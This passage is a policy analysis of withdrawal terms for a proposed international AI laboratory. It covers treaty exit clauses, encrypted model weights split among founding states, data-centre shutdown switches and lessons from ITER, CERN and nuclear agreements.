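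The draft treaty has no article on withdrawal, but it describes itself as an interim arrangement, which a permanent one must replace within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Lawyers could disagree about whether that counts as a provision on termination. If it does not, the presumption under Article 56 would be that members may not leave. If it does, Article 56 would not apply, and a member would normally need the consent of all the others to leave. Either way, eight founders would join an organisation in which one country could outvote them, without a clear right to leave. Most other organisations with unequal votes have an exit clause.

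Forethought proposes technical protection for the smaller founders instead. Half of the project's chips would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, and at least two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

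With nine founders, six must combine their parts to decrypt the models. If three left and kept their parts, the other six could still do this, but if four left, the remaining five would need help from a former member. The draft does not cover this case, but a notice period would solve it by giving members time to divide the weights again among those staying. They would also need to cancel the departing states' access to the shutdown switches, because otherwise a former member could threaten to turn off a laboratory it no longer paid for.

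### What a departing member could take

No laboratory of this kind exists, so the following table is an extrapolation from nuclear supply agreements and shared laboratories.

| What might leave | Could the others get it back? | Protection before the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips on the member's territory | in principle, like a reactor | shutdown switches, or data centres in another country |
| Model weights | no, because copies may remain | encryption, with the key divided among members |
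| Know-how | no | limits on who sees the most sensitive work |
| Staff | only if they choose to return | good jobs that remain open to a former member's citizens |

Model weights are the hardest part to protect. A country that returns nuclear fuel to its supplier no longer has that fuel, and inspectors can weigh what arrives. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A departing member could hand over the drive and keep a perfect copy, and no inspection could prove that no copy remained. Return rights like those in nuclear cooperation agreements would therefore achieve very little for weights.

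A stolen copy loses some of its value because it does not improve while the laboratory trains better models, and because the former member needs chips to run it. The other members could refuse to sell that country more chips. But this would not help much if the model could already design a biological weapon, since it would be just as dangerous two years later, even if better models existed.

Encryption protects the weights only in storage, so a country with a data centre on its territory might seize them while the model was running. Forethought intends the shutdown switches mainly for the case in which the United States takes over the data centres after the project has developed AGI. The switches would have to work within minutes and survive an attempt to disable them. A withdrawal clause could not provide this protection, because a government that intended to seize a data centre would not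 give a year's notice.

If a country withdrew from a joint AI project, its staff would take their knowledge with them. Forethought proposes a project that would contract the work to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If the United States left such a project, most of the contractors' employees would probably stay where they were and keep working, now for an American programme, whereas New Zealand's departure would change hardly anything. The ITER agreement deals with a similar imbalance by forbidding the host to withdraw. An agreement on an international AI laboratory could copy that rule, but the United States would have the most power to ignore it and might refuse to join on those terms.

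### Terms from other laboratories

A single long lock-in period suits an international AI laboratory less well than it suits a fusion reactor. ITER's ten-year lock-in was meant to cover the construction of one machine. Companies have built AI data centres in months, and if quarterly sales of computing power kept doubling every nine months, they would grow about 10,000-fold in ten years. Few governments could predict whether they would still want to take part after ten years. CERN and EMBL can fix a minimum period and a spending limit for each programme. An AI laboratory could do the same for each new data centre or generation of models, which would prevent members from leaving halfway through a training run without committing them for a decade.

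ITER's rule that a departing member still owes its full construction contribution could carry over to an AI agreement almost unchanged. Forethought's plan would raise money in stages by selling shares in the project, so a departing member could owe its contribution to the current stage but not to later ones. The plan does not specify what would happen to a former member's shares. If the member kept them, it would continue to receive profits from an organisation whose rules no longer bound it. The other members might therefore want a right to buy the shares back, or to hold them as security for the debt.

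Scher and colleagues list several stronger measures that parties could add to an agreement on limits, most of which would also suit a laboratory. Two countries could install switches in each other's chip clusters to shut the clusters down permanently. All new chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, so a former member's chips would stop if the others no longer approved them. Members could also put their most important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner withdrew.

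These measures do not depend on a departing state's cooperation, which is a great advantage over a promise to pay or return something. But they also carry risks. A hacker who took control of the shutdown system could disable every member's chips at once. A member might threaten to withhold its approval in an unrelated dispute, such as one over tariffs. The country that hosted the data centres could seize them. Some of the technology also still needs to be developed, and governments would have to install it before any member wanted to leave.

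Opt-outs would work badly for limits on training, as they would in the submarine treaty. If the United States objected to a lower limit, China would almost certainly object too. Scher and colleagues allow no opt-outs. The technical body can change the limits unless the Executive Council vetoes the change, and in an emergency the technical body's director can change them immediately for up to 30 days. This procedure resembles the adjustments under the Montreal Protocol.

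In a joint laboratory, an opt-out from a particular programme would do less harm. A member that objected to a military project, for example, could refuse to fund it and stay in the other programmes, much as CERN's members can. It would lose access to that project's results, and the other members would have to cover its share of the cost. But a member should not be able to opt out of the laboratory's security rules, because one badly protected copy of the weights is enough for a thief to steal them.
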